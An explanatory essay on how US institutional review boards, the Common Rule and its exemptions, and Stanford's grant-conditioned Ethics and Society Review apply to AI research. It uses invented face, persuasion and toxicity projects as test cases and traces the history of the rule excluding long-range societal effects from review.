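# Human-Subjects Review Boards, Grant-Conditioned Ethics Review and the Societal Harms of AI Research

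## What do research review boards do, and what is a review tied to grant money?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that examines research on people before it starts. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. In the United States, these boards work under a federal regulation called the Common Rule, which is meant to protect the people being studied. Much artificial intelligence (AI) research has no human subjects in that sense. The researchers work on an algorithm or a dataset, and the people at risk are often those whom the resulting system will later affect. In 2020, Stanford University began a different kind of review for such work, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). AI researchers at Stanford must complete it before the university's AI institute releases certain grants.

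### From the Belmont Report to the Common Rule

The American rules grew out of abuses of research subjects. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg trials produced a code for judging physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The most notorious case in the United States was the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which the US Public Health Service followed the untreated disease in poor, rural Black men. The researchers withheld effective treatment to avoid interrupting the study, long after it became generally available. According to the University of Illinois, Congress responded to the public outrage by commissioning a statement of ethical principles. The National Research Act of July 1974 set up a national commission to write it. The commission deliberated monthly for nearly four years and held four days of discussions at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont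 Conference Center in February 1976. Its Belmont Report appeared in April 1979.

The report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes in full, names three principles and attaches a practical requirement to each:

- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. In practice it calls for informed consent.
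- Beneficence means doing no harm, and making possible benefits as large and possible harms as small as one can. It calls for an assessment of risks and benefits.
- Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who enjoys its benefits. It calls for fair selection of subjects, so that researchers do not turn to welfare patients, ethnic minorities or prisoners simply because these people are easy to reach or to manipulate.

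In *ESR* (2021), Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, the Stanford group behind the ESR, trace the IRB to the Belmont Report, but boards are somewhat older. *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), dates major versions of the federal rules to 1966 and 1974, and the Belmont Report itself lists IRB members among its intended readers. The commission that wrote the report gave the existing system a shared rationale. HHS and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised their regulations on that basis in 1981. In 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted one text, hence the name Common Rule, and a revised version took effect in 2018. HHS now lists 21 departments and agencies, among them the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense.

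Each Belmont principle has a counterpart in the criteria a board must apply. Researchers must seek informed consent from every subject or from someone legally entitled to give it. They must minimize the risks to subjects, and those risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits for the subjects and the importance of the expected knowledge. They must also select subjects equitably. Under the regulation, as set out in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, nobody may begin a covered, federally supported study until the agency has received certification that an IRB has reviewed and approved it. Some categories of human-subjects research are exempt from this requirement.

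Boards seldom reject studies, but they often require changes. Around 2000, when there were about four thousand boards, the AAUP cited a study prepared for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) which found that they rejected few proposals outright but approved fewer than 20 percent as submitted, so review usually led to a changed study. About three quarters of the research they reviewed was clinical or biomedical, and the AAUP's main complaint was that boards too often applied medical standards to social science, where those standards fit badly. This complaint is also relevant to AI research, because the review system wasn't designed for computing either.

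The Belmont Report considers the risks that research may pose to subjects, their families and society at large, although it gives special weight to the subjects. The Common Rule is narrower. One of its clauses tells boards to exclude the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge from the risks they review.

### A condition on federal money

The Common Rule covers human-subjects research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Most university research on people is subject to it because of a federal grant. A company or private foundation that studies people with its own money may fall outside the rule, though other laws may apply. The FDA, for example, separately regulates clinical investigations of drugs, biological products and medical devices under its authority over those products.

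An assurance of compliance, as HHS defines it, is a written document in which an institution commits itself in advance to follow the human-subjects regulations. The institution signs it, not the board or the individual researcher. The standard version is the Federalwide Assurance, which institutions file with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the system. The 2017 text of OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects* obliges the institution to give its board meeting space and enough staff, to renew the assurance every five years, and to report promptly any unanticipated problem involving risks "to subjects or others". The words "or others" suggest that the drafters knew a study could endanger people who were not in it. OHRP expects about 13,000 institutions to submit the form each year, according to CITI Program's *OHRP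 Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)*.

Funding then depends on certification of each study. Under NIH's *Reminder of Requirement for Certification of IRB Approval* (2026), for example, grantees may not spend any NIH funds on non-exempt human-subjects research without certifying the date of final IRB approval. A pending or conditional approval does not count. NIH can also make an award early, with a restriction that bars the human-subjects part of the work until the certification arrives.

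Until recently, an institution could tick a box on the assurance form to extend the Common Rule to all of its non-exempt human-subjects research, whoever paid for it, and OHRP could then oversee that research too. Many universities also had similar policies of their own. The AAUP said in 2000 that roughly 75 percent of the largest research institutions reviewed all human-subjects research. OHRP announced in its *July Newsletter* (2025) that it planned to remove the box, and HHS reported in spring 2026 that the new form was live. The assurance in OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029* applies only to research that a Common Rule agency conducts or supports. Universities can still send privately funded studies to their boards, but they now do so only under internal policy, without OHRP oversight.

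The AAUP, which defends academic freedom, rejected some researchers' objection that any compulsory prior review violates that freedom. It argued that nobody has a right to federal funds free of conditions, and that an agency that may require scientific value before it pays may also require that the risks be reasonable. This argument doesn't depend on who bears the risks, so it would equally support a funder who asks about harm to society. It doesn't show that such a condition would work, however. The AAUP also warned that a board that banned research because people found it offensive, such as research on abortion or on race and intelligence, would be a real threat to academic freedom. That danger seems greater where reviewers judge effects on society, because people disagree far more about what counts as a harm to society than about what counts as a physical injury.

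### The Ethics and Society Review

A grant-conditioned review is one that researchers must complete before a funder releases a grant. Federal human-subjects review is already an example, and Bernstein and colleagues note that the IRB system arose from a requirement for taking public funds. Their own scheme also makes funding conditional on review, but it reviews the risks that research poses to society. The money comes from a funding program inside one university, and no federal regulation requires the review.

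The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began with an email about a rejected grant. In it, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that institutional review boards looked at risks to human subjects and not at risks to human society. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein turned the remark into a proposal, as he recalls in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. They run the review with the political scientist Margaret Levi and the biomedical ethicist David Magnus. Their main partner, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), holds back a grant until its applicants complete the process. Applicants must describe their project's risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other societies, and say how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines then responds.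 Stanford HAI (2024) reported that by November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for about 25 awards of up to $75,000 each, still requires a one-page ESR statement.

### Who can be harmed

The phrase "harms of AI research" covers harms to people with very different relations to a study, who can usefully be divided into four groups.

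**Subjects** are, roughly, the people an investigator gathers information about, either by dealing with them directly or by using private data that identify them. Someone who tries out a robotic assistive device in a laboratory is a subject, and an injury from the device is the kind of harm IRBs exist to prevent. Bernstein and colleagues report that several early applicants to the ESR wrote about this sort of risk, and that the organizers had to revise their instructions to explain that such risks were the IRB's responsibility.

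**Non-subjects** are living people whom a study exposes to risk but who do not meet the regulatory definition of a human subject. For example, one of the larger projects that the ESR reviewed planned to test AI tutoring systems in schools. If researchers in such a trial record data only on the pupils, a teacher whose lessons the system disrupts is a non-subject. The harm to the teacher may be as real as any harm to a pupil, but the definition depends on whose information the investigator obtains, and exposure to risk alone does not meet it.

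**Members of a group** can suffer whether or not they took part in the research. The ESR panel saw such a risk in the same tutoring project. A system that learns to keep students engaged over the long term might do best by concentrating on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting students from groups with high dropout rates, traditionally those from poorer families. Most of the students affected would never have met the researchers. This group harm can arise even if every participant in the trial consented and came away unharmed.

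**Society at large** is the widest class, including societies other than the researchers' own. Another Stanford team proposed models for analyzing remote sensing data in sustainability work. The team pointed out that intelligence and military organizations in authoritarian states could adopt the models for mass surveillance. This is an example of dual use, the possibility that someone will use research done for a good purpose to cause harm. The researchers thought the added risk was small because such states could already collect the data they needed. The panel replied that this rested on an assumption about which datasets malicious actors would find attractive. Examining how the study treated its participants could not settle the disagreement.

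The classes overlap. A pupil from a poor family who takes part in the tutoring trial is both a subject and a member of the group that the system may neglect. Researchers can also attend carefully to one class and overlook another. Magnus told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences about a team developing wearable robotic devices that did "a great job" on the risks to its research participants. But the team had not considered the privacy problems likely to arise once people wore the devices outside the laboratory.

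The two reviews also don't divide the four classes neatly between them. IRBs are responsible for research subjects. The ESR prompt that Bernstein and colleagues published in 2021 has headings for society, groups within society and the world. It has no heading for the teacher in the classroom, so applicants would have to identify the teacher as an indirect stakeholder themselves.

This raises two questions. The first is which harms of AI research fall outside the boards' jurisdiction, and whether that is because of the definition of a subject, the clause on long-range effects or simply the boards' habits. The second is whether a condition on grants can address those harms without too great a burden. Such a condition binds only those who need the money, and it takes up researchers' and reviewers' time. Magnus called scale the ESR's biggest challenge, since reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals is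 very different from reviewing 35 or 40.

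## Which AI research counts as human-subjects research?

Whether an AI study needs a board's approval depends on five questions. Does the Common Rule, or the institution's own policy, cover the work? Is it research? Do the researchers obtain information about a living individual? If they never interact with or intervene on that person, is the information private and identifiable? And is the study exempt? The answer to any of these questions can remove the need for approval, and for much AI research one of the early answers does. AI studies have no separate process. Pratt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research*, takes researchers at the University of California, San Diego, through the standard questions in their usual order.

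Three invented projects will serve as test cases. Each has a federal grant and a home at an American university.

- In the **face project**, researchers download a million photographs that people have posted on open web pages. They train a model to estimate a person's age and mood from the face.
- In the **persuasion project**, researchers recruit adults online, have each of them talk to a chatbot that argues for a policy, and measure their opinions before and after.
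- In the **toxicity project**, researchers train a model on published laboratory measurements to predict how poisonous a chemical is.

### Coverage, and the meaning of "research"

Section 46.101 limits the rule to research with federal support or another tie to a participating agency, and each agency adopts the rule separately. For AmeriCorps, the federal agency for community service, it took effect only on November 29, 2024 (AmeriCorps, 2024). Under the text HHS publishes, agency heads have the final say on whether the rule covers a particular activity. They can extend it to work it would otherwise miss, or waive it if the procedures used instead are consistent with the Belmont Report.

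A university's own policy can require board review of research without human subjects. Marymount University's notice to researchers, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, requires review of any research that uses AI, although most such projects may then qualify for exemption. Under such a policy, even the toxicity project would go to the board.

Section 46.102 defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". All three projects meet this definition, but some AI testing does not. A hospital that tests a purchased model on its own patients just to decide whether to keep it is probably not trying to produce generalizable knowledge. It probably is if it designs the same test so that other hospitals can learn from the result.

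The section also lists four kinds of activity that do not count as research:

- journalism and scholarship that focus on particular individuals, such as biography
- public health surveillance by or for a public health authority
- the collection and analysis of information for a criminal justice agency, where the law or a court order authorizes it solely for criminal justice purposes
- authorized operations in support of intelligence, defense or other national security missions.

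Work on face recognition could therefore count as research in a university laboratory but fall outside the definition when a police force does something similar for an investigation.

Much AI research also relies on data that somebody else collected for another purpose. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the health secretary, addressed such data in its July 2022 recommendations on AI. In the committee's view, collecting data as part of a research proposal clearly fits the definition, but a clinic that keeps medical records isn't doing research, and neither are people who write social media posts. The rule becomes relevant only when an AI researcher reuses the material, and that reuse is often exempt.

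### A living individual "about whom"

A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information through "intervention or interaction with the individual", and then uses, studies or analyzes it. An intervention may be a physical procedure or a change that researchers make to someone's environment, and an interaction may be just a conversation. The definition also covers people the investigator never meets, if the investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about them.

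Only this second way requires the information to be private and identifiable. In the persuasion project, the chatbot's arguments are an intervention and the researchers analyze the participants' opinions, so the participants are human subjects even if nobody records their names.

The toxicity project does not count as human-subjects research, because its data describe chemicals and the researchers neither interact with anyone nor hold private information. If they added hospital records of poisoned patients, they would have to consider whether those records identified anyone.

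The face project is harder to classify because its researchers have no contact with the million people in its photographs. These people are human subjects only if the photographs are both private and identifiable. The definition of private information covers behavior in a setting where a person "can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place". It also covers information that someone provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. A photograph that its owner posted on an open web page fits neither description well, so on the usual reading the project has no human subjects.

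This reading has weak points. Some of the people in the photographs may be bystanders who never knew that anyone had taken or posted the picture. SACHRP also warned against applying traditional ideas of "private" and "public" to the internet, where people often have to share information to take part at all. The revised rule also added the word "generates" to the definition, so it covers identifiable private information that researchers create from other material. If the face model inferred a medical condition and the researchers could readily tell whose face it was, they would arguably have generated identifiable private information, and the people in the photographs would be subjects. Estimates of age and mood are less obviously private.

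Information is identifiable if the person's identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator" or associated with the information. Removing names can therefore take a dataset outside the Common Rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), even a genome sequence does not count as readily identifiable without a name, address or other identifier attached. A team that receives ten thousand chest scans without names, and cannot readily work out whose they are, has no human subjects and so needs no exemption.

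AI makes this test less reliable because it helps people match supposedly anonymous records to individuals. SACHRP also worried that researchers can combine large datasets to infer sensitive facts that people never disclosed. The committee wondered whether this amounts to creating "virtual subjects", whom researchers can study in much the same way as identifiable people but without the regulation.

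### Studies of an algorithm

On one reading of "about whom", a study of an algorithm has no human subjects, because the research question and findings are about the model's performance and people only supply the data. If this reading were right, almost any machine learning study could avoid review.

The reading confuses what the information is about with what the research question is about. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) point out in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that research always aims at general knowledge and is in that sense never about the individual. Medical researchers may want to learn how a treatment affects blood pressure in everyone with a certain disease, but they measure it in particular patients, and those patients are subjects. By the same reasoning, researchers who train a diagnostic model on identifiable patient records have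 human subjects, even if they publish only the model's accuracy. SACHRP likewise concluded that people whose identifiable private information is used in AI research should count as human subjects.

Some researchers reach a defensible answer for the wrong reason. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has a checklist on which authors report whether they obtained IRB approval or an equivalent. *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates* (2026) marked the question as not applicable because it reanalyzed de-identified, public-use survey data and involved no "original human-subjects research". De-identification is a good reason under the Common Rule, but the lack of original research is not, since the rule also covers the reuse of identifiable private data. In *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), experts rated molecules that AI systems had proposed for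 drug discovery. The paper reported no approval, saying the study "carries no risk". But risk does not determine who is a subject, and a better argument would have been that the ratings were about the molecules, not the experts.

### Are the people who label data subjects?

That argument is much more contentious when researchers hire crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These workers label images, write questions or judge a model's answers. Researchers interact with them and use what they produce, which seems to meet the "contact" part of the definition. The dispute is over whether the information is about the workers or only comes from them.

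Some cases are clear. Kaushik and colleagues describe an experiment in which crowdworkers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies. These workers were human subjects, because the researchers analyzed how deception varied with the writers' age and gender. At the other extreme, researchers have paid workers to mark the parts of speech in a text and then trained a model on the labels. They learned nothing of interest about the workers, who were therefore not subjects.

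Review boards define human-subjects research differently. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which interviews about things, products or policies might not count as human-subjects research. Loyola University's guidance counted any interaction with participants through surveys, interviews, assessments or observations, if the researchers meant to publish the data. It did not distinguish information about people from information obtained from them. Under Loyola's guidance, most crowdworkers who label data would probably be human subjects.

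Kaushik and colleagues favor the narrower view, arguing that the same task should have the same classification whoever does it. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks this makes them subjects of their own experiments, so workers who do the same labeling shouldn't be subjects either. If supplying information for research were enough, every member of every research team would be a subject, because colleagues constantly exchange information that they use in their work. The narrower view seems the better reading of the text, since the broader one makes the words "about whom" almost redundant. Labeling may still be harmful, and Kaushik and colleagues would leave the protection of these workers to employment and workplace safety rules.

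Recent papers show the same split. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), raters scored language models' answers to fictional requests for advice. A departmental ethics committee at Ben-Gurion University in Israel approved the study, and the raters received a consent form that disclosed the minimal risk. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), annotators judged whether rewritten policies meant the same thing and whether benchmark questions were clear. The researchers wrote that such "work-for-hire annotation" fell below their institution's threshold for review. In *ReasoningShield* (2025), the researchers wrote that their work was not human-subjects research because their experts "only annotated" text for safety. The tasks were similar, and the classification depended on the institution or the researchers.

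The narrower view also opens a loophole. Some researchers collected answers from crowdworkers, trained models on them and released the data with anonymous worker numbers. A second team then studied the workers by training models on the released data to predict which worker had written a given document. The first team may not have needed review, because it didn't analyze information about the workers. The second may not have needed it either, because it had no contact with them and didn't know their identities. If one team had done all of this in a single study, it would have needed review. Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the definition, so that a team that collects such data through contact and publishes it would need approval. The change wouldn't stop one team from splitting its work into two studies and keeping the data private, so they also want boards to look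 at related studies together.

Nobody knows how often research using crowdworkers goes without ethics review that it should have had. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 crowdsourcing papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 of the papers mentioned IRB review or exemption. Some of the other studies may have had approval that went unreported, and many may not have needed it.

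### What the exemptions cover

A study with human subjects may still be exempt. The University of Arizona's *Exempt Research* (2020) describes exempt work as human research with very low risk. Section 46.104 lists eight exempt categories, three of which matter most for AI.

**Category 2** covers research that involves only educational tests, surveys, interviews or the observation of public behavior. At least one of the following must also be true:

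- The researchers record the information in such a way that nobody can readily tell whom it came from.
- Disclosure of the answers could not reasonably expose the subjects to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- The records are identifiable, and an IRB carries out a limited review.

A study that gives recruited adults and a language model the same reasoning test to compare their scores would normally fit this category. The persuasion project does not, because its researchers try to change people's opinions, which goes beyond testing, questioning or observing them. Its opinion surveys would qualify on their own.

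**Category 3** covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance to take part. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation gives playing an online game as an example. The researchers may collect information only through spoken or written responses, data entry or audiovisual recording, and they must meet one of the same three conditions on identity, disclosure or limited review.

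The persuasion project could qualify for the exemption if, for example, participants had a ten-minute conversation about a local recycling scheme, knew they were talking to a chatbot, and gave answers that were recorded without names. A lasting change of opinion would not rule out the exemption unless it was also significant and adverse. The project would be much less likely to qualify if the chatbot argued against a medical treatment that participants need, or if the conversations continued for weeks. If the researchers present the chatbot as human, the exemption applies only if participants agreed in advance to be unaware of, or misled about, the study's nature or purpose.

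**Category 4** covers secondary research, the reuse of identifiable private information or biological specimens, without a requirement for consent under the Common Rule. It is the most important category for AI, and it has four branches:

- **Publicly available information.** Section 46.102 does not define this phrase. University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* takes it to mean information that any member of the public can get without special permission, including data that are for sale, searchable online or available in a library.
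- **Information recorded without identities.** Researchers may look at identifiable records if they write down only what cannot readily be traced to a person, do not contact the people and do not re-identify them. At Pittsburgh, even a temporary link to the identities breaks this condition.
- **Health information under HIPAA.** The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act is the main federal law on medical privacy. Where it already regulates the researchers' use of health records, the Common Rule steps back to avoid duplication. A hospital team could train a diagnostic model on identifiable records in this way. It would still generally need the patients' authorization under HIPAA, or a waiver from an IRB or privacy board.
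- **Government data.** This branch covers research by or for a federal agency with information that the government collected for other purposes, provided that the agency follows certain federal privacy laws. A model that an agency trains on its own benefit records might qualify.

The University of Pittsburgh also notes that, since the 2018 revision, the data no longer have to exist when researchers submit their plan. An AI team can therefore plan to use future records as well as existing ones.

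The public branch gives the researchers on the face project a second argument against board review. If a board decided that the photographs were private, the researchers could reply that they were also publicly available. It may seem odd that information can be both, and the boundary between private and public is unclear. Pittsburgh explains that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in publicly available data, but then such data would hardly be private in the first place. Either way, the researchers avoid review. The branch for information recorded without identities would help them less, because a photograph of a face can itself reveal who someone is. The public branch would also be harder to claim for a medical condition that the model had inferred, since nobody had published that.

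Other exempt categories apply to particular kinds of AI research. Category 1 covers normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings, if they are unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn, so some trials of AI tutors could be exempt. Category 5 covers federal projects that study public benefit programs. Categories 7 and 8 allow researchers to store and reuse identifiable data if people gave broad consent, meaning consent to a general description of future research rather than to one particular study.

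The exemptions are narrower for vulnerable subjects. Category 3 excludes children. Category 2 covers giving children educational tests and observing their public behavior without taking part in it, but not surveying or interviewing them. Category 4 applies to children, so the face project would still qualify under its public branch if it included photographs of them. None of the exemptions applies to research aimed at prisoners.

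### Limited review, and who decides

Some exempt studies need limited review, a partial form of board review. When research in category 2 or 3 keeps identifiable records, the board checks only that the study has adequate provisions for privacy and confidentiality. The chair or one experienced member can do this alone, although only the full board can reject a study. The board doesn't have to review the study again each year unless it decides otherwise.

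The regulations do not require an IRB to confirm every exemption, though researchers often assume they do. Kaushik and colleagues cite section 46.109(a) for such a requirement, but that provision gives boards authority over exempt research only where limited review is a condition of the exemption. OHRP's *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* confirm that the regulations do not specify who decides. The office recommends that investigators not decide on their own, because of the conflict of interest, but it accepts that a university might let a researcher fill in a checklist, file it and start work at once, if the procedure leads to correct results. The FAQs still use the section number from before 2018.

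In practice, universities tend to be stricter than this. At Arizona, a designated board member decides whether a study is exempt. Under the University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes*, researchers assess their own studies and staff verify the assessment, joined by a board member for limited review. Ohio State University's *Exempt Research* gives an expected decision time of about three weeks and requires consent whenever an exempt study involves interaction with participants. The persuasion project would therefore need consent at Ohio State even if it were exempt.

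A study that the rule covers and does not exempt goes to the board, but not always to a full meeting. Under expedited review, the chair or an experienced member can approve certain studies whose risks are no greater than those of daily life or routine examinations. SACHRP expected most AI research on identifiable private data to qualify for expedited review if it needed review. It also thought boards would very probably waive informed consent, because researchers could not practicably ask everyone in a large dataset.

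No audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to show how consistently boards classify AI studies. Recent work has concentrated on the questions boards ask researchers once a study is under review. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025), for example, introduced a form with questions about bias, hallucinations and other problems of AI, but did not change what the board expects of a study. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* criticizes a similar set of questions that Makridis and colleagues piloted. The pilot measured reviewers' attitudes, such as how easy they found it to assess a project, but not whether their decisions changed. The questions also offered no guidance on whether a study was exempt or needed expedited or full review.

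Under the Common Rule, many AI studies of de-identified secondary data have no human subjects, so they need neither exempt nor expedited review. Some advice overstates the requirements. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, for example, says that such studies generally qualify for one of these two kinds of review. A hospital may still sensibly go beyond the federal minimum to check that its data really are de-identified.

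### Has the rule changed?

The basic tests have not changed since the revised rule took effect, and in April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the 2018 definitions as current. A final rule of October 2024, listed in OHRP's *2024 Announcements & News Releases*, only aligned the subparts on pregnant women, prisoners and children with the Common Rule.

Federal guidance on AI has consisted mainly of advice and discussion. SACHRP's July 2022 recommendations are not binding. The committee concluded that much AI research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants, because the exemptions predated the widespread use of AI and very large datasets. It asked the health secretary to consider a clearer distinction between public and private information, and even whether identifiability was still a useful limit. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use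 of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) added further recommendations that October. In September 2024 OHRP held a workshop on AI and the Common Rule, which Azar (2024) describes as a platform for exchanging ideas.

The revised rule requires the participating agencies to reexamine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and at least every four years after that, and to assess which technologies can generate identifiable information. In 2022 SACHRP was still urging the health secretary to follow through. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed re-identification by AI as an open issue, along with whether the rule should apply to secondary research that uses identifiable private data to develop AI.

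HHS is considering a broader revision of the Common Rule that may well reduce review. The changes under consideration in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* include clearer terminology, wider exemptions for some low-risk research and easier approval of very small changes to a study. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan, quotes the department as wanting to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities". HHS had not published a proposed rule when Gill wrote on September 20. If the final version widens the exemptions, more AI studies with human subjects could avoid full review, although SACHRP was concerned that too many already did.

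### The status of the three projects

Under the present rule, only the persuasion project clearly has human subjects, and even it could be exempt. These results do not depend on what the finished models might do to people outside the studies.

| Project | Status under the Common Rule | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Face project | Probably no human subjects; if the photographs count as private, probably exempt as publicly available information | Photographs from closed accounts, or a model that infers private facts about people whom the researchers can readily identify |
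| Persuasion project | Human-subjects research; exempt under category 3 if the conversation is brief and benign and the other conditions hold | Participants under 18, deception without advance agreement, or a likely lasting harm, any of which would require expedited or full review |
| Toxicity project | No human subjects, so no exemption is necessary | The addition of identifiable patient records |

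## Why are boards told not to weigh long-range effects?

Even when a board reviews an AI study, it is told not to weigh the study's long-range effects. This instruction comes from one sentence in section 46.111 of the Common Rule, which sets the criteria for approving research. Federal officials gave little explanation for the sentence when they adopted it in 1981, so most of the reasons people now give for it came later.

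### The wording of the clause

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, a board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. It should consider only the risks and benefits of the research itself, and not, for example, the side effects of a drug that patients would have taken anyway. The board also "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as "the possible effects of the research on public policy", among the risks for which it is responsible. These quotations are from the Justice Department's copy of the rule, current in July 2026. HHS's copy of the sentence differs only in abbreviating "for example".

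The regulation does not define "long-range". A harm can still count if it appears many years later, though the word might suggest otherwise. If an experimental radiation treatment could give a subject cancer twenty years later, the board must weigh that risk, because the cancer would come from the treatment and not from anyone's use of the findings.

The phrase "applying knowledge gained" matters more in setting the limit, because it separates what happens in a study from what people later do with its results. In the persuasion project, where a chatbot tries to change participants' opinions, the board can consider whether the conversations might distress someone or whether the researchers will store the answers safely, but it should not consider whether a political campaign might use the published results to mislead voters. The phrase fits less well when a study produces a working model as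 well as findings. It is unclear from the text whether someone who downloads the chatbot and misuses it is applying knowledge, since they have arguably only run a program.

Public policy is only an example, so the clause also covers other uses of research, such as commercial or military ones. But the example suggests that the drafters were thinking of effects that depend on later decisions by other people, such as legislators.

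The words "should not" are milder than "shall", the usual language of legal duty, which the same section uses when it opens by listing what a board "shall determine". People still generally treat the clause as a ban, and SACHRP called it a "preclusion" in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). A board member who worries about the uses of a study can presumably still mention this to the researchers, but the board cannot properly refuse approval on that ground.

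The clause also applies only to risks. A board must still weigh the importance of the expected knowledge, which often depends on what people may later do with it. Read literally, the regulation lets a board consider the lives that a cancer study's results might eventually save, but not any harm that the same results might eventually cause.

### From the national commission to the 1981 rule

The clause goes back to the commission that wrote the Belmont Report. Congress had also asked the commission to study the review boards, which by then operated at about 500 institutions. The commission sponsored a survey of board members, researchers and subjects at 61 institutions, held three public hearings, and completed its report on the boards in September 1978. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the forerunner of HHS, published the report that November in *Protection of Human Subjects*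 (1978).

The commission's fourth recommendation contains the test of reasonable risk that boards still apply, but it doesn't mention long-range effects. According to HHS's later account, the commission also advised that the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from research should not count among the risks boards are responsible for reviewing.

This may seem odd, since the same commission wrote in the Belmont Report that research can pose risks to society at large. The Belmont Report set out principles for research in general, while the 1978 report dealt with the job of one kind of committee. That difference probably explains the apparent inconsistency, since a risk can matter morally without being that committee's responsibility.

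The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare then adopted the commission's criteria for approval, including the exclusion of long-range effects, in a draft regulation, *Proposed Regulations Amending Basic HEW Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects* (1979), published on August 14. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the final rule, *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy* (1981), on January 26, and it took effect that July.

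In the preamble to the final rule, HHS summarized more than 500 comments on the commission's report and the draft. Very few concerned long-range effects. A few commentators found the exclusion unclear and wanted HHS to delete it, and a few others agreed with it. HHS kept it and tried to clarify it, explaining that boards should weigh the harm and the good that carrying out a study might do, but not "the possible long-range effects of research on public policy". The public-policy example probably entered the regulation at this point. The explanation also seems more even-handed than the regulation, since it appears to exclude long-range benefits as well as risks.

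HHS did not say why boards should leave these effects out, but its decision on a related matter gives some idea of its thinking. The draft would have required boards to judge whether a study's scientific methods were appropriate. Many commentators replied that boards lacked the expertise, and some feared that the requirement would subvert academic freedom or stifle innovative research. HHS withdrew the requirement, saying that peer review and similar mechanisms already assessed methods. One could make the same objections to having boards judge the future effects of research on society, but HHS did not name anyone else who would judge them.

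The exclusion also fit the 1981 regulations, which reduced boards' work by exempting most survey and interview research. HHS expected boards to concentrate on the projects that most deserved their attention.

### The reasons people have given since

A common defense of the clause is that nobody can predict the social effects of research well enough to base a decision on the predictions. Benya (2011), in *Considering the Social Implications of Science with the Scientific Research*, attributes this argument to the bioethicist Alan Fleischman and colleagues, who wrote that such predictions are very speculative. A board can estimate the chance of a side effect from earlier trials, but it has no comparable way to estimate the chance that a legislature will pass a law because of a study, or that the law will do harm.

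This is a good argument about distant effects, but it is weaker than it seems. Boards already have to forecast when they judge the importance of the expected knowledge, and some applications are easy to predict because they are the purpose of the research. For example, a team that builds a system to rank job applicants presumably hopes that employers will use it.

Fleischman and colleagues also argued that the clause insulates boards from politics. Suppose economists want to test whether a welfare program helps people find work. If they find that it doesn't, the legislature may cut the program and leave poor families worse off. A board that counted this as a risk of the study might stop the economists from learning something true and useful, and its members' views on welfare would probably influence the decision. The AAUP has a similar worry about boards that ban offensive research. Fear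 of this kind of suppression seems to be the most widely accepted reason for the clause. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 22 countries, includes a report on the United States by Mark Rothstein, who writes that people generally take the clause to mean that possible bad consequences for society should not prevent beneficial research.

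Rothstein also mentions a quite different interpretation, that the clause protects subjects. If a board could count every life that a vaccine might save, it could justify almost any danger to the few hundred people in the trial. Excluding long-range effects would keep such possible benefits from outweighing the subjects' interests. HHS's 1981 explanation partly supports this reading, because it refers to benefits as well as risks. The regulation itself supports it less well, because the clause mentions only risks and boards still count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favor.

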